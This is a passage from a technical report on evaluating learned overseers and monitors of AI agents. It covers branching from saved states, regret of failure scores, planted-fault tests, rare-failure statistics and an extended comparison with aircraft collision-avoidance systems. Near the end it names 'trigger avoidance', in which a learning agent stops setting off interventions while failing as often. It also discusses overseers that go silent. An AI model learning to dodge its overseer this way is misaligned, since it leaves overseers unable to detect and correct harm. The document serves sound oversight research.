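For a paired comparison, the number of tasks needed is roughly

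7.85 × s / δ²

where s is the share of tasks on which the two conditions give different results, and δ is the true difference in success. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a difference of 2 points, δ is 0.02.

| Tasks with different results | Tasks needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,000 |
| 10% | about 2,000 |
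| 20% | about 3,900 |
| 45%, as on the hammer task | about 8,800 |

Without pairing, distinguishing a 72% success rate from a 70% one would take about 8,100 tasks in each group. Pairing greatly reduces that number when the agent is consistent and the overseer seldom intervenes, but only slightly when results often change by chance. Running both conditions from the same saved state removes the chance differences that arise before the intervention (see "Measuring what one intervention changes").

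Small tests can easily mislead. When a test has 324 pairs and the results differ in 45% of them, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Sheng and colleagues tried to predict each overseer's gain on later scenes from its first 324 pairs, and missed by up to 7.9 points. Their full experiment could detect the 13.5-point gain on the hammer task but not a 2-point gain on the other tasks.

### When the agent cannot safely run alone

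Some agents are too dangerous to run unsupervised even in a test, for example because they can move large sums of money. The evaluator still needs to estimate the null policy's score, and three methods can partly substitute for measuring it.

In shadow mode, the learned overseer records what it would do while the existing overseer or a person stays in control. This is safe, and it shows how often the new overseer would intervene and whether it would flag known problems. It does not show what those interventions would achieve or how the agent would behave after them. Sheng and colleagues' monitor would have passed such a test because it missed no failures on any of the four tasks, yet the corrections that followed its alarms helped on only one. Shadow mode also cannot establish whether a payment that the existing overseer blocked would have done harm.

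In a simulator, the agent can run alone and fail without consequences, but the simulator has to model the effects of interventions correctly as well as ordinary operation. One of Kong and Fresca's learned models predicted the flow objective almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9996, but its predictions of how the objective would respond to a change in the action correlated at only 0.459 with the true response. This model led to the 18% increase. An evaluator should therefore check the simulator against some real interventions before trusting its estimates of an overseer's value.

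Engineers can also withdraw the interventions in stages. They might skip a random 10% of those the overseer wants to make, then 25%, then 50%, and stop if harm increases. They must then extrapolate to estimate the score with no interventions, and the trend may not be a straight line. On HotPotQA, random interventions on 50% and 20% of steps led to success rates of 41.7% and 48.3%. A straight line through these points predicts 52.7% with no interventions, but the agent scored 57.0%. Chance may explain part of the gap.

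Random withholding provides more information if engineers record the probability of withholding at each decision point. Sawarni and colleagues tested this with a customer-service agent. A stronger model reviewed each of the agent's proposed actions with probability one half. From 2,280 runs, they estimated how much nine other policies would gain over never reviewing. Each policy reviews every action of one type and no others. They then ran each policy directly in 456 episodes, and the direct result fell inside the estimated interval for eight of the nine.

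These estimates depend on a model of how the effects of several reviews combine, because few runs resemble the null policy. If a task has ten decision points and each gets a review with probability one half, only one run in 1,024 goes entirely without review. If reviews are withheld 10% of the time, only one run in ten billion does. Sawarni and colleagues note that their intervals are reliable only if the model is right. If engineers always review a certain action, such as a large payment, the data contain no evidence about what would happen without that review.

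## Measuring what one intervention changes

Comparing overseers over whole tasks gives the average effect of everything they do. It does not identify which interventions helped, or which states an overseer should not have let pass, and the second question matters most for an overseer that has gone quiet. To answer it, the evaluator needs the intervention value of individual states. Let h be everything that has happened in a task so far. Q_i(h) is the expected score after intervention i, minus any charges, and Q_continue(h) is the expected score if the agent carries on. The intervention value is

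τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

Zhang and colleagues call this difference the intervention's advantage. An overseer that can only intervene or wait should intervene when it is positive.

The effect of one intervention can't be measured from ordinary logs, because each task in them took only one path. If the monitor rolled back an action and the booking then succeeded, the log doesn't show whether the booking would have succeeded without the rollback. Averages over many tasks can also mislead. Suppose the monitor rolls back actions in tasks that are going badly, and these tasks succeed 40% of the time when they would have succeeded 30% of the time without rollbacks. If the other tasks succeed 80% of the time, comparing the two groups makes the rollbacks look harmful even though they helped.

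### Running both branches

In a test environment, the evaluator can create the missing result by branching from the same state:

1. Run the agent and save the complete state at selected decision points.
2. Restore a copy and check that it matches the original.
3. Let the agent continue from one copy. In another, make the intervention and then let the task run to its end.
4. Repeat both branches several times, score them and subtract the averages.
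5. Train an overseer on the results, or compare them with the choices an existing overseer makes.

Copying the complete state matters because the agent's history omits facts that affect the outcome, such as whether a venue is about to close. A faithful snapshot gives both branches the same hidden facts. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that the average difference between the branches' outcomes over many snapshots therefore estimates the true difference in expected outcome, even if nobody knows what those facts are.

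In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replayed failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office with one action changed. In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen language models each proposed one replacement action. The researchers tested each proposal five times by restoring the state, making the replacement and letting the agent finish. As a placebo, they also reran the agent's own action five times from the same state.

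Nine of the models rewrote the email. The agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one of five with the placebo, so the estimated value was +0.6 or +0.8. Another model changed the refund made one step earlier. The agent failed all five attempts after that change but succeeded in three of five with its own refund, which gives a value of −0.6.

The placebo also shows how much credit an overseer could get without correcting anything. For 62 failed runs, Canale and Soulis picked a random step and reran the agent's own action from there. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

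### Why a risk score may not be enough

The intervention threshold derived earlier uses one value of r and one value of d for every task. In practice, both vary from state to state, so an intervention can be worth a lot in one state and nothing in another with the same risk of failure.

Suppose the agent has an 82% chance of failing if it continues in either of two equally common states. A handoff to a stronger agent always succeeds in the first state and always fails in the second. Success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05 from the score. An overseer that can distinguish the states should hand off in the first, for 0.95, and quit in the second, for 0, which averages 0.475. An overseer that receives only the failure risk has to treat the two states alike. It would average −0.64 by continuing, −0.05 by handing off and 0 by quitting, so it should always quit.

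Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let g(h) be the summary an overseer uses, such as a failure score, and let A*(h) be the set of best actions in state h. The summary is sufficient for control if there is a decision rule f such that

f(g(h)) ∈ A*(h) with probability 1

A summary is sufficient if some rule that uses only the summary always picks a best action. If the only choices are to continue or intervene, the summary has to determine whether τ is positive or negative, but not how large it is. Either choice is fine when τ is zero. The loss from an insufficient summary is the gap between the best score possible with full knowledge of h and the best possible with g(h) alone. In the example, this loss is 0.475.

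Recalibrating a failure score makes its probabilities more accurate but does not close this gap. If T is a strictly increasing function, then

T(g(h)) > T(t) exactly when g(h) > t

Every threshold on the new score therefore selects the same states as some threshold on the old one. Recalibration can still help an overseer that uses a fixed threshold, such as 60%, or calculates expected loss from the probability. But if engineers can choose the threshold, recalibration gives them no new rules.

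Zhang and colleagues measured this using regret, the average amount by which an overseer's choices fall short of the best branch in each state. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Another method, isotonic regression, gave the same score to some states whose scores had previously differed, and it raised regret from 0.358 to 0.462 when applied to a failure score. Better calibration therefore would not have reliably fixed the rollback critic, which predicted failures well but still did harm.

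### Changing only the training label

If the problem is that a failure score contains no information about the intervention, training an overseer on intervention outcomes should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld with agents built on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. From each saved state, they let the agent continue, handed the task to the benchmark's built-in expert planner, or quit. They used the rewards from the example above and subtracted 0.01 per step.

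They then trained several overseers that differed only in the label they learned to predict. Each used the same 26 features of the task so far, the same type of model and the same method for setting two thresholds. The main test used 568 states from 26 runs. For a second test, with eight runs, they sampled states at regular intervals through each task.

| What the overseer learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, second test |
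|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Score if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Handoff score minus score from continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Score after the handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |

Replacing the yes-or-no failure label with the score after a handoff reduced regret by 0.419 in the main test (95% interval 0.340 to 0.501). Replacing it with the score from continuing helped much less, so the improvement came mainly from learning about the handoff.

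Predicting the intervention value itself, which is the handoff score minus the score for continuing, did worse than predicting only the handoff score, probably because the overseer could also quit. A difference of +0.2 may mean that the handoff scores 0.5 and continuing scores 0.3, or that they score −0.6 and −0.8, in which case quitting is better than both. An overseer that predicted both scores and used a rule suited to comparing them had the lowest regret in the main test, at 0.069.

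The branches also show why a failure score did so badly here. Among states with a score above 0.7, the handoff was the best choice in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together across that range. Regret with the failure score was 0.275 even when the researchers chose thresholds using the test results. An overseer that used one prediction about the handoff, with settings chosen on separate data, had a lower regret of 0.229.

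The advantage depends on an intervention that works. When the expert took only two or three steps and then stopped, overseers that predicted a single handoff outcome had higher average regret than the one that predicted failure. Predicting both scores was the only approach that still helped. On other benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues compared failure-triggered oversight with a controller that used all the features and learned from the branches. The controller reduced regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld, but by only 0.076 on ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) and 0.029 on GSM8K (maths problems). On HotpotQA the reduction was 0.019, which could be chance.

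In a pilot with eight states per method, the researchers replaced the expert with prompts for the agent to reflect or make a new plan. These prompts did better than continuing in at most one of the eight states, and every trained controller chose to quit. Giving up on such prompts may well be correct, but eight states are too few to show that they never help.

### Fewer handoffs and more successes

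The same researchers then let the overseers make decisions during 300 new ALFWorld tasks. Once an overseer handed a task over, GPT-5.4, the stronger agent, finished it. The researchers had trained the overseers on branches with the same handoff and did not change them during the test. The utility in the last column combines the rewards and charges.

| Overseer | Handed off | Quit | Succeeded | Failed | Utility |
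|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | −0.391 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |
| Failure-triggered | 48.0% | 26.7% | 37.3% | 36.0% | −0.146 |
| Learned from branches | 35.0% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 0.020 |

The overseer that learned from branches handed off fewer tasks than the failure-triggered one, and more tasks succeeded. Quitting is also an intervention, but the share of tasks with any intervention still fell, from 75% to 63%.

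This is selective intervention by the definition used here, because success was 21 percentage points higher than under the null policy. Degenerate suppression cannot explain the gain over the failure-triggered overseer, which was already helping. In percentage points of success, the gain divides into

7.7 = (24.0 − 37.3) + (45.0 − 24.0) = −13.3 + 21.0

The first bracket is negative, so switching the failure-triggered overseer off would have lowered success. With a charge of 0.05 per handoff, the reduction in handoffs accounts for less than 0.01 of the 0.166 gain in utility.

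The published rates also allow a rough comparison with random handoffs at the same rate. If engineers handed off a random 35% of tasks and let the agent continue on the rest, about 30% of all tasks would succeed (0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 24%). The learned overseer reached 45%, even though it also gave up on more than a quarter of the tasks, so its choice of tasks or its timing must have contributed.

The utility figures are less impressive than the success rates. Quitting every task at the first decision scores −0.010, only 0.030 below the learned overseer, and Zhang and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for that difference. Of the two easy policies available to an overseer rewarded this way, quitting every task scores far better than never intervening. An evaluator who looked only at utility could mistake an overseer that quits every task for a good one.

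Zhang and colleagues also say they cannot tell how much of the online gain came from better stopping and how much from better handoffs. The overall quitting rate barely changed, but the learned overseer may have quit different tasks. To separate the two effects, they propose testing a learned overseer that can only continue or quit, and giving overseers a fixed budget of handoffs.

### Counting the interventions an overseer let pass

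Branching can also show what was lost when an overseer stopped intervening. The evaluator lists the states where the intervention value was positive and counts how many of them the overseer did not intervene in. If the overseer never intervenes, the evaluator can take these states from runs of the agent alone, because the overseer would encounter the same states.

Suppose the evaluator saves six states from different tasks of the calendar agent and runs each branch ten times. The last three columns show where the reference overseer and overseers A and B would order a rollback.

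| What the agent has just done | Success if it continues | Success after a rollback | Value | Reference | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a search that found nothing | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| Entered the wrong date | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +0.3 | yes | no | yes |
| Opened the wrong person's calendar | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.2 | no | no | no |
| Tried to book a venue that has closed down | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | yes | no | no |
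| Compared two suitable times | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −0.4 | yes | no | no |
| Opened the correct booking form | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −0.5 | yes | no | no |

The reference overseer's rollbacks have a total value of −0.1, so overseer A does better than the reference by making none. But A missed all three useful rollbacks, worth 1.0 in total, while B missed one, worth 0.2. Neither made a mistake by leaving the agent alone at the closed venue, where failure was certain with or without a rollback.

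Chance can wrongly put states on this list. With ten runs per branch, the true effect behind the +0.2 for the wrong calendar could easily be zero. With one run per branch and a 50% chance of success either way, a rollback would seem to help in a quarter of all states. The evaluator should therefore use one set of runs to find the promising states and a new set to measure their value.

A positive value also doesn't prove that the overseer could have recognised the opportunity. To check that, the evaluator can train a simple overseer on some of the branches, using only the information available to the silent overseer, and test it on the rest. If the simple overseer gains more than the null policy, the silence was not justified.

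In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set each monitor's alarm threshold to minimise the total cost of completing simulated robot tasks. An alarm triggered either a reset, which restarts the task, or a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, sometimes releases its grip, and retracts before the policy resumes. In five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention, the threshold chosen this way produced no alarms on new episodes. None of the eight was clearly better than never intervening.

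Suppressing resets made sense. One monitor detected 88% of failures, but on average only 87 steps before the time limit, which saved the equivalent of about 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again on a task it would have completed. Since only 14% of episodes failed, using the monitor to trigger resets would have broken even only if it raised false alarms in about 1% of successful episodes, and it raised them in 7.25%.

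Staying silent is harder to justify when a scripted recovery is available. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues branched from every saved state in 66 failed episodes of one robot policy. In 14 episodes, at least one state gave the robot an estimated 50% or better chance of success if it simply continued. Including the scripted recovery as an option raised the number of such episodes to 34. A silent monitor would miss the 20 additional opportunities. But the monitors tested could not find such moments reliably enough to show a benefit, and the script reduced the number of recoverable failures for a deliberately weakened version of the policy. A better monitor might therefore justify intervening where these did not.

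### When branching gives the wrong answer

Many real environments do not allow an exact replay. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as obstacles that a text history cannot overcome. For example, if the calendar agent is booking a table at a real restaurant, the last table may be gone by the time the evaluator runs the second branch.

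*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, requires each restored state to pass checks of its tool outputs, database values and file hashes before the agent may act. A simulated user also writes new replies in each branch, since the old ones might not fit what the agent now does. A command that depends on the network can still make a later replay diverge. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that all 3,000 replays in one test reproduced the robot's movements exactly, but another test showed that some branches received observations that differed from those in the original run. They had to correct the software and run those branches again.

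Running each branch only once is another source of error. Zhang and colleagues usually did this, so they repeated the handoff and continuation branches five times from 72 states on each of two benchmarks. The best action changed in 4.2% of states on ALFWorld and 8.3% on ScienceWorld, mostly where the choices were nearly equal. By contrast, it changed at nearly half of the decision points that Liu and colleagues relabelled. One run per branch may be enough when an intervention has a large effect, but not when the differences are small.

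*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) avoids the effect of luck differently, by judging each intervention only on what was known before it. On 50 software tasks, the judge rated 109 of an overseer's 242 interventions beneficial and 27 harmful. The number of tasks solved rose from 15 to 22. This method doesn't reward poor advice when a run succeeds by luck, but it relies on the judge to recognise good advice.

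Collecting both branches took Zhang and colleagues about twice as long as collecting continuations alone, and replaying to states in the middle of tasks took 4 to 17 hours per run of the experiment. They reduced the time by branching where the overseer's predictions were least certain. In a separate test with four possible actions, a quarter of the additional branches gave 92% of the improvement.

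The value of intervening now depends on what later interventions could achieve, and this is the hardest problem to remove. Suppose the calendar agent has a 40% chance of success if left alone until the end of the task, and a 60% chance after a rollback now. Comparing the branches gives the rollback a value of +0.2. But if waiting one step and then rolling back would succeed 70% of the time, intervening now is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' continuation branches leave the agent alone until the end, so they omit the option of intervening later and can overvalue immediate action.

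If each branch contains only one intervention, as in SURE-Act's training data, the measurements can also overstate the value of repeated interventions. An evaluator can instead leave the overseer on after the branch point, so that both branches include its later choices. The measured values then apply only to that version of the overseer, and further training outdates them.

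## Testing an overseer that almost never acts

A higher score is evidence of better oversight only if the score reflects the harms the overseer is meant to prevent. Even if a benchmark's scoring rules count every harm, its score may not reflect a rare one, because that harm may never occur during the test.

Suppose the calendar agent pays the wrong person in one task out of 2,000 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, completes every other task. Overseer E blocks 80% of these wrong payments, and by mistake it also blocks 0.06% of sound tasks. An evaluator tests the agent on 300 tasks. The chance that none of them includes a wrong payment is

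(1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

In 86% of such tests, the agent alone scores 100%, so an overseer can at best match it. Overseer E scores lower than the agent if it blocks a single sound task.

Running more tasks helps only slowly. The evaluator needs about 6,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing even one wrong payment, and one is too few to measure an overseer's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an overseer that halves the rate of wrong payments, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 94,000 tasks with the overseer and as many without it.

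### What a clean test rules out

A test with no failures still limits how common failures can be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n tasks produces no wrong payments, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the true rate, because any higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean tasks, the bound is 1%, which is 20 times the calendar agent's true rate of wrong payments. To claim a rate below one in 2,000, the evaluator needs 6,000 clean tasks.

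The rule assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble those the agent will face in use. Thirty variations on each of ten tasks are weaker evidence than 300 different tasks. The bound applies to the agent and overseer together, so if the overseer never intervened, a test with no failures is evidence only about the agent.

Some systems fail too rarely to be tested by waiting for failures. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a new system is at least that safe would take 300 million flight hours without a collision, or about 34,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

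### Tests that put the failures in

Evaluators can instead plant faults. They might change the payee's account number in 100 tasks and count how many of the wrong payments the overseer blocks. Overseer E would block about 80, and a silent overseer would block none. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate the share E blocks to within about 8 percentage points. Without planted faults, the agent would need about 200,000 ordinary tasks to make 100 wrong payments.

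An overseer that blocks everything would get a perfect score on planted faults, so the test also needs ordinary tasks. The evaluator must then restore the real proportions by weighting each case by its frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test, a method called importance sampling. If 100 of 1,000 test tasks contain a wrong payment, each of those has a weight of 0.0005/0.1 = 0.005, and each ordinary task has a weight of 0.9995/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Overseer E misses 20 wrong payments, so the estimated rate of missed wrong payments in real use is 20 × 0.005 / 1,000, or one in 10,000 tasks. Without the weights, the estimate would be one in 50.

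Planted faults don't show how often real failures occur, so that rate has to come from another source. Nine hundred ordinary tasks are also too few to measure rare false alarms. Even if the overseer blocks none of them, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three is about 330 mistaken blocks per 100,000 tasks.

Another approach is to make failures more common, by weakening the agent or giving it harder tasks than it had during the overseer's training. In the earlier example with overseers A and B, the agent failed 300 of 1,000 tasks alone. The table shows how many tasks it would complete with each overseer if it failed 600 alone instead and each overseer's recovery and disruption rates stayed the same.

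| Overseer | Agent fails 30% alone | Agent fails 60% alone |
|---|---|---|
| None, or A (never intervenes) | 700 | 400 |
| Reference | 620 | 440 |
| B (selective) | 740 | 501 |

Overseer A beats the reference overseer by 80 tasks when the agent is competent but trails it by 40 when the agent is weak. This is because the reference overseer's rollbacks save 120 tasks and ruin 80 with the weak agent. Overseer B's contribution grows from 40 tasks with the competent agent to 101 with the weak one.

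But the rates may change, because a weakened agent can fail in different ways and respond differently to the same intervention, as the weakened robot policy did to the scripted recovery.

Under these tests, a suppressed overseer does not intervene on planted faults it could have recognised and fixed, even when failures become more common. A selective overseer blocks most of those faults, leaves ordinary tasks alone and intervenes more often as the agent gets worse.

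An overseer whose restraint is justified is harder to identify, because it may also ignore every planted fault. To tell whether it was right not to intervene, the evaluator has to branch from each fault and compare the outcomes with and without an intervention (see "Measuring what one intervention changes").

Whether an overseer is right to hold back can also depend on how often the agent fails, as with the monitor whose flags were worth acting on when the agent failed 30% of its tasks but not when it failed 2%. A monitor with a fixed rule may be unable to detect a change in the failure rate, so engineers need to track the rate themselves and repeat the test when it changes.

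### When planted faults mislead

A planted fault can be much easier to spot than a real one. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) trained a controller to stop agents whose plans an attacker had altered. The controller reads a language model's critique of the plan and answers HALT or CONTINUE. Wang had not kept the original critiques, so the training data instead paired flagged plans with a text beginning "Safety concern detected" and unflagged plans with "Plan looks correct".

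| Controller | Attacks that succeed, clear critiques | Attacks that succeed, ambiguous critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword rules | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Untrained model with a prompt | 1.87% | 2.63% |
| Trained controller | 1.84% | 0.71% |

With clear critiques, training added almost nothing, as expected when the opening words reveal the answer. The gain with ambiguous critiques is more interesting, but judging it requires a comparison with the always-halt baseline, which Wang describes but leaves out of the table. That baseline would rank first because by definition it lets no attacks through, though it also stops every harmless task.

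In one category of ambiguous critique, labelled "scope confusion", the trained controller stopped every attack and every harmless task, just as a baseline that always halts would. The untrained model let 3% of those attacks through and stopped no harmless tasks, so training had made the controller worse for most purposes in this category. Across all ambiguous critiques, the controller's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and needless halts, was still 99.5 out of 100.

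The mix of cases explains why halting was an attractive default. HALT was the right answer in 918 of 1,556 test cases, or 59%, and the training data had about the same share. The reward was +10 for a correct halt, +5 for correctly continuing, −3 for a needless halt and −10 for a missed one. (Wang describes the penalty for a missed halt as ten times that for a needless one, but these figures make it just over three times.) If a share q of cases calls for a halt, the two trivial policies earn on average

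- always halt: 10q − 3(1 − q)
- always continue: 5(1 − q) − 10q

Always halting earns more than always continuing whenever q exceeds 29%. When q is 59%, as in the planted data, always halting earns 4.7 and always continuing loses 3.9. With the same rewards but only one attack in 2,000 cases, always halting would lose 3.0 and always continuing would earn 5.0, so which policy scores better depends on how common attacks are.

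The labels also omit some of the harm. The critique missed the attack in 138 of the 1,056 test cases that contained one, and these cases are labeled CONTINUE. A controller that let all 138 attacks through would match the labels for those cases.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Aviation engineers have worked on these problems for decades, because a collision-avoidance system should stay silent on most flights and still act correctly when two aircraft are about to collide. Large airliners worldwide use TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When it predicts a dangerous approach, it gives the pilots a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. In oversight terms, the pilots and their aircraft are the supervised agent, and each advisory is an intervention.

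Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand, but a computer derives the rules of its successor, ACAS X, from a statistical model of how aircraft move. ACAS X is therefore closer to a learned overseer. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method. The designers set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and a small one for each advisory, with further penalties for reversing or strengthening an advisory. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. For each combination of positions and speeds, it averages the penalties of the situations each choice could lead to, adds any penalty for the choice itself, and records the choice with the lowest total. The aircraft consults the resulting table once a second.

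The calculation works backwards, so the value it assigns to staying silent now takes into account the option of alerting later. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best choice can be to wait and see which ends up higher.

#### Counting what the system prevents and causes

In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) tested an early version of this approach against TCAS II in 500,000 simulated close encounters. They ran each encounter with and without the system from the same random seed, so the flight paths were identical until a pilot responded to an alert. They also oversampled encounters likely to end in a near-collision (a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically), then reweighted the results to match real encounter frequencies.

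Each pair of runs has one of six outcomes. The table shows the published probabilities, which exclude altimeter errors, as counts per million encounters.

| Outcome | Near-collision without the system | Alert | Near-collision with the system | TCAS II | Optimised logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | no | no | no | 489,000 | 869,000 |
| False alarm | no | yes | no | 508,000 | 128,000 |
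| Correct detection | yes | yes | no | 2,930 | 2,880 |
| Late alert | yes | yes | yes | 61 | 45 |
| Missed detection | yes | no | yes | 0 | 63 |
| Induced conflict | no | yes | yes | 36 | 85 |

This is the two-by-two table with the alerts added. Correct detections are recoveries and induced conflicts are disruptions. The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the notation of the two-by-two table,

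risk ratio = (1 − r) + d(1 − p)/p

The first term is the unresolved risk, from near-collisions the system failed to prevent, and the second is the induced risk, from those it caused. A ratio below 1 means that the system reduces risk overall, which is equivalent to p·r > (1 − p)·d.

Including altimeter errors, the results were:

| | Encounters with an alert | Risk ratio | Unresolved | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
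| TCAS II | 51.1% | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Optimised logic | 13.1% | 0.136 | 0.092 | 0.044 |

The optimised logic alerted about a quarter as often as TCAS II but left about two and a half times the risk of a near-collision. This difference in risk would be hard to see in an average over all encounters, because 99.96% ended without a near-collision under the optimised logic and 99.98% under TCAS II, compared with 99.69% without any system.

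In a simpler simulation, Kochenderfer and colleagues varied the penalty for alerting. With a low penalty, up to 99% of encounters ended safely, but the system alerted far too often. With a high penalty, it stopped alerting, and the share fell to about 80%, the same as with no system. The section "How the reward can make inaction the best policy" derives this effect for a single intervention.

Each alert cost gives one point on a curve of safety against alert rate. The researchers proved that no other policy with the same alert rate can have fewer conflicts, if the model is right and the calculation is exact. Comparing whole curves shows whether a new system is better at choosing when to alert or merely alerts less often. The 500,000-encounter test used only one alert cost, so it can't show whether the optimised logic would have matched TCAS II at a higher alert rate.

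#### Fewer alerts and less risk

The results were more favourable two years later, after the design team had repeatedly tested and adjusted ACAS X. Its risk ratio was 0.048, compared with 0.090 for TCAS II on the same encounters, and Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a 40% overall fall in alerts. A system that simply suppressed its alerts could not have produced that result, because its risk ratio would have moved towards 1.

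The improvement was uneven. Advisories fell from 42,079 to 18,598 where aircraft deliberately flew 500 feet apart vertically, but rose from 7,580 to 10,363 during approaches to parallel runways. The optimisation had not modelled these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together with little risk unless someone makes an error.

The team used four kinds of test:

- recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted;
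- encounters generated by a statistical model of the airspace;
- simulations of particular procedures, some with planted errors by pilots or controllers;
- stress tests more extreme than anything in the radar recordings.

The recordings show how often a new system would disturb normal flights, but they contain too few near-collisions to measure safety. Researchers therefore use generated encounters as well. For the official European evaluation, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), researchers used 12 million flight hours of radar data to generate encounters equivalent to about 30 billion hours. At the rate that Kuchar and Drumm give, 12 million hours would contain no collision 89% of the time, while 30 billion hours would contain about 300. Where a recorded aircraft had received an advisory, the researchers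 removed its effect from the flight path. They could then estimate what would have happened without an overseer, even though TCAS had stayed on.

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS II and increased the safety benefit by 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advisories. TCAS II still did better in one altitude band when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

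ACAS Xa issued an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II, which could have been a sign of suppression. EUROCONTROL found that the aircraft converged very slowly in all the encounters without an advisory, and its safety simulations showed no added risk from them. Withholding advisories in these cases therefore appears justified, but EUROCONTROL's report recommends mentioning this in training material, since pilots might otherwise expect an advisory every time.

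In tests where one pilot ignored the advisory, ACAS Xa's safety benefit was about 47% greater than TCAS II's. Such tests matter because an optimised system relies on its model of the people it advises. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that logic optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when real pilots do not. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that simulations used for evaluation can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are less likely to respond if they treat responses as equally likely in every encounter.

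The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, adopted provisions for ACAS X in March 2022 (*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*). In 2023, EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, proposed introducing the system in European airspace (*Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04*). EUROCONTROL's researchers had recommended monitoring the system in service as well, because simulations built on past traffic cannot include every future risk.

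### What to report beside the mean score

An evaluation of a quiet overseer should report four things in addition to its average score:

- missed harms, meaning severe failures that still happen with the overseer present;
- induced harms, meaning failures that its interventions cause;
- its intervention rate at each level of severity, including on sound tasks;
- the same figures for the policies of never intervening and always intervening.

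The table applies this to the agent that makes one wrong payment in 2,000 tasks and shows the expected results for 100,000 tasks. Overseer F is a control that blocks tasks at random, as often as overseer E does.

| Policy | Wrong payments made | Sound tasks blocked | Share of wrong payments blocked | Share of sound tasks blocked | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.95% |
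| Always intervene | 0 | 99,950 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Overseer E | 10 | 60 | 80% | 0.06% | 99.89% |
| Overseer F | 50 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.85% |

An overseer that never intervenes scores best on the share of tasks completed correctly, while one that blocks everything would score best on the number of wrong payments alone. Overseers E and F both intervene in 0.1% of tasks, so the overall intervention rate cannot distinguish them, but the rates by severity can. Overseer E prevents 40 wrong payments and mistakenly blocks 60 tasks, so it is worth having if a wrong payment is more than one and a half times as bad as a mistaken block.

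A score can even rise while severe errors become more common, as SURE-Act's did. In Itkin's simulation of content moderation, the average value of what users posted was about 2.21 whether the classifier was perfect or raised many false alarms (p = 0.96). But the separate measure of harm, which concentrates on "bridge" users, more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.088. These users were too few to affect the average.

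Combining harms into one score requires judging how bad each one is. Itkin tried 27 sets of weights and found that the classifier with many false alarms was worse than the perfect one under every set. Where the ranking does change with the weights, publishing each harm separately lets the people the overseer will affect choose their own weights.

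## When the supervised agent is learning too

The comparisons so far assume that the agent stays the same while engineers change the overseer. An agent that is still in training can adapt to interventions, and the intervention rate can then fall without any change in the overseer. A falling rate has three possible explanations:

- *Agent improvement*: the agent gets into trouble less often, so the overseer has less reason to intervene.
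- *Trigger avoidance*: the agent stops doing whatever sets off interventions, but fails or causes harm as often as before.
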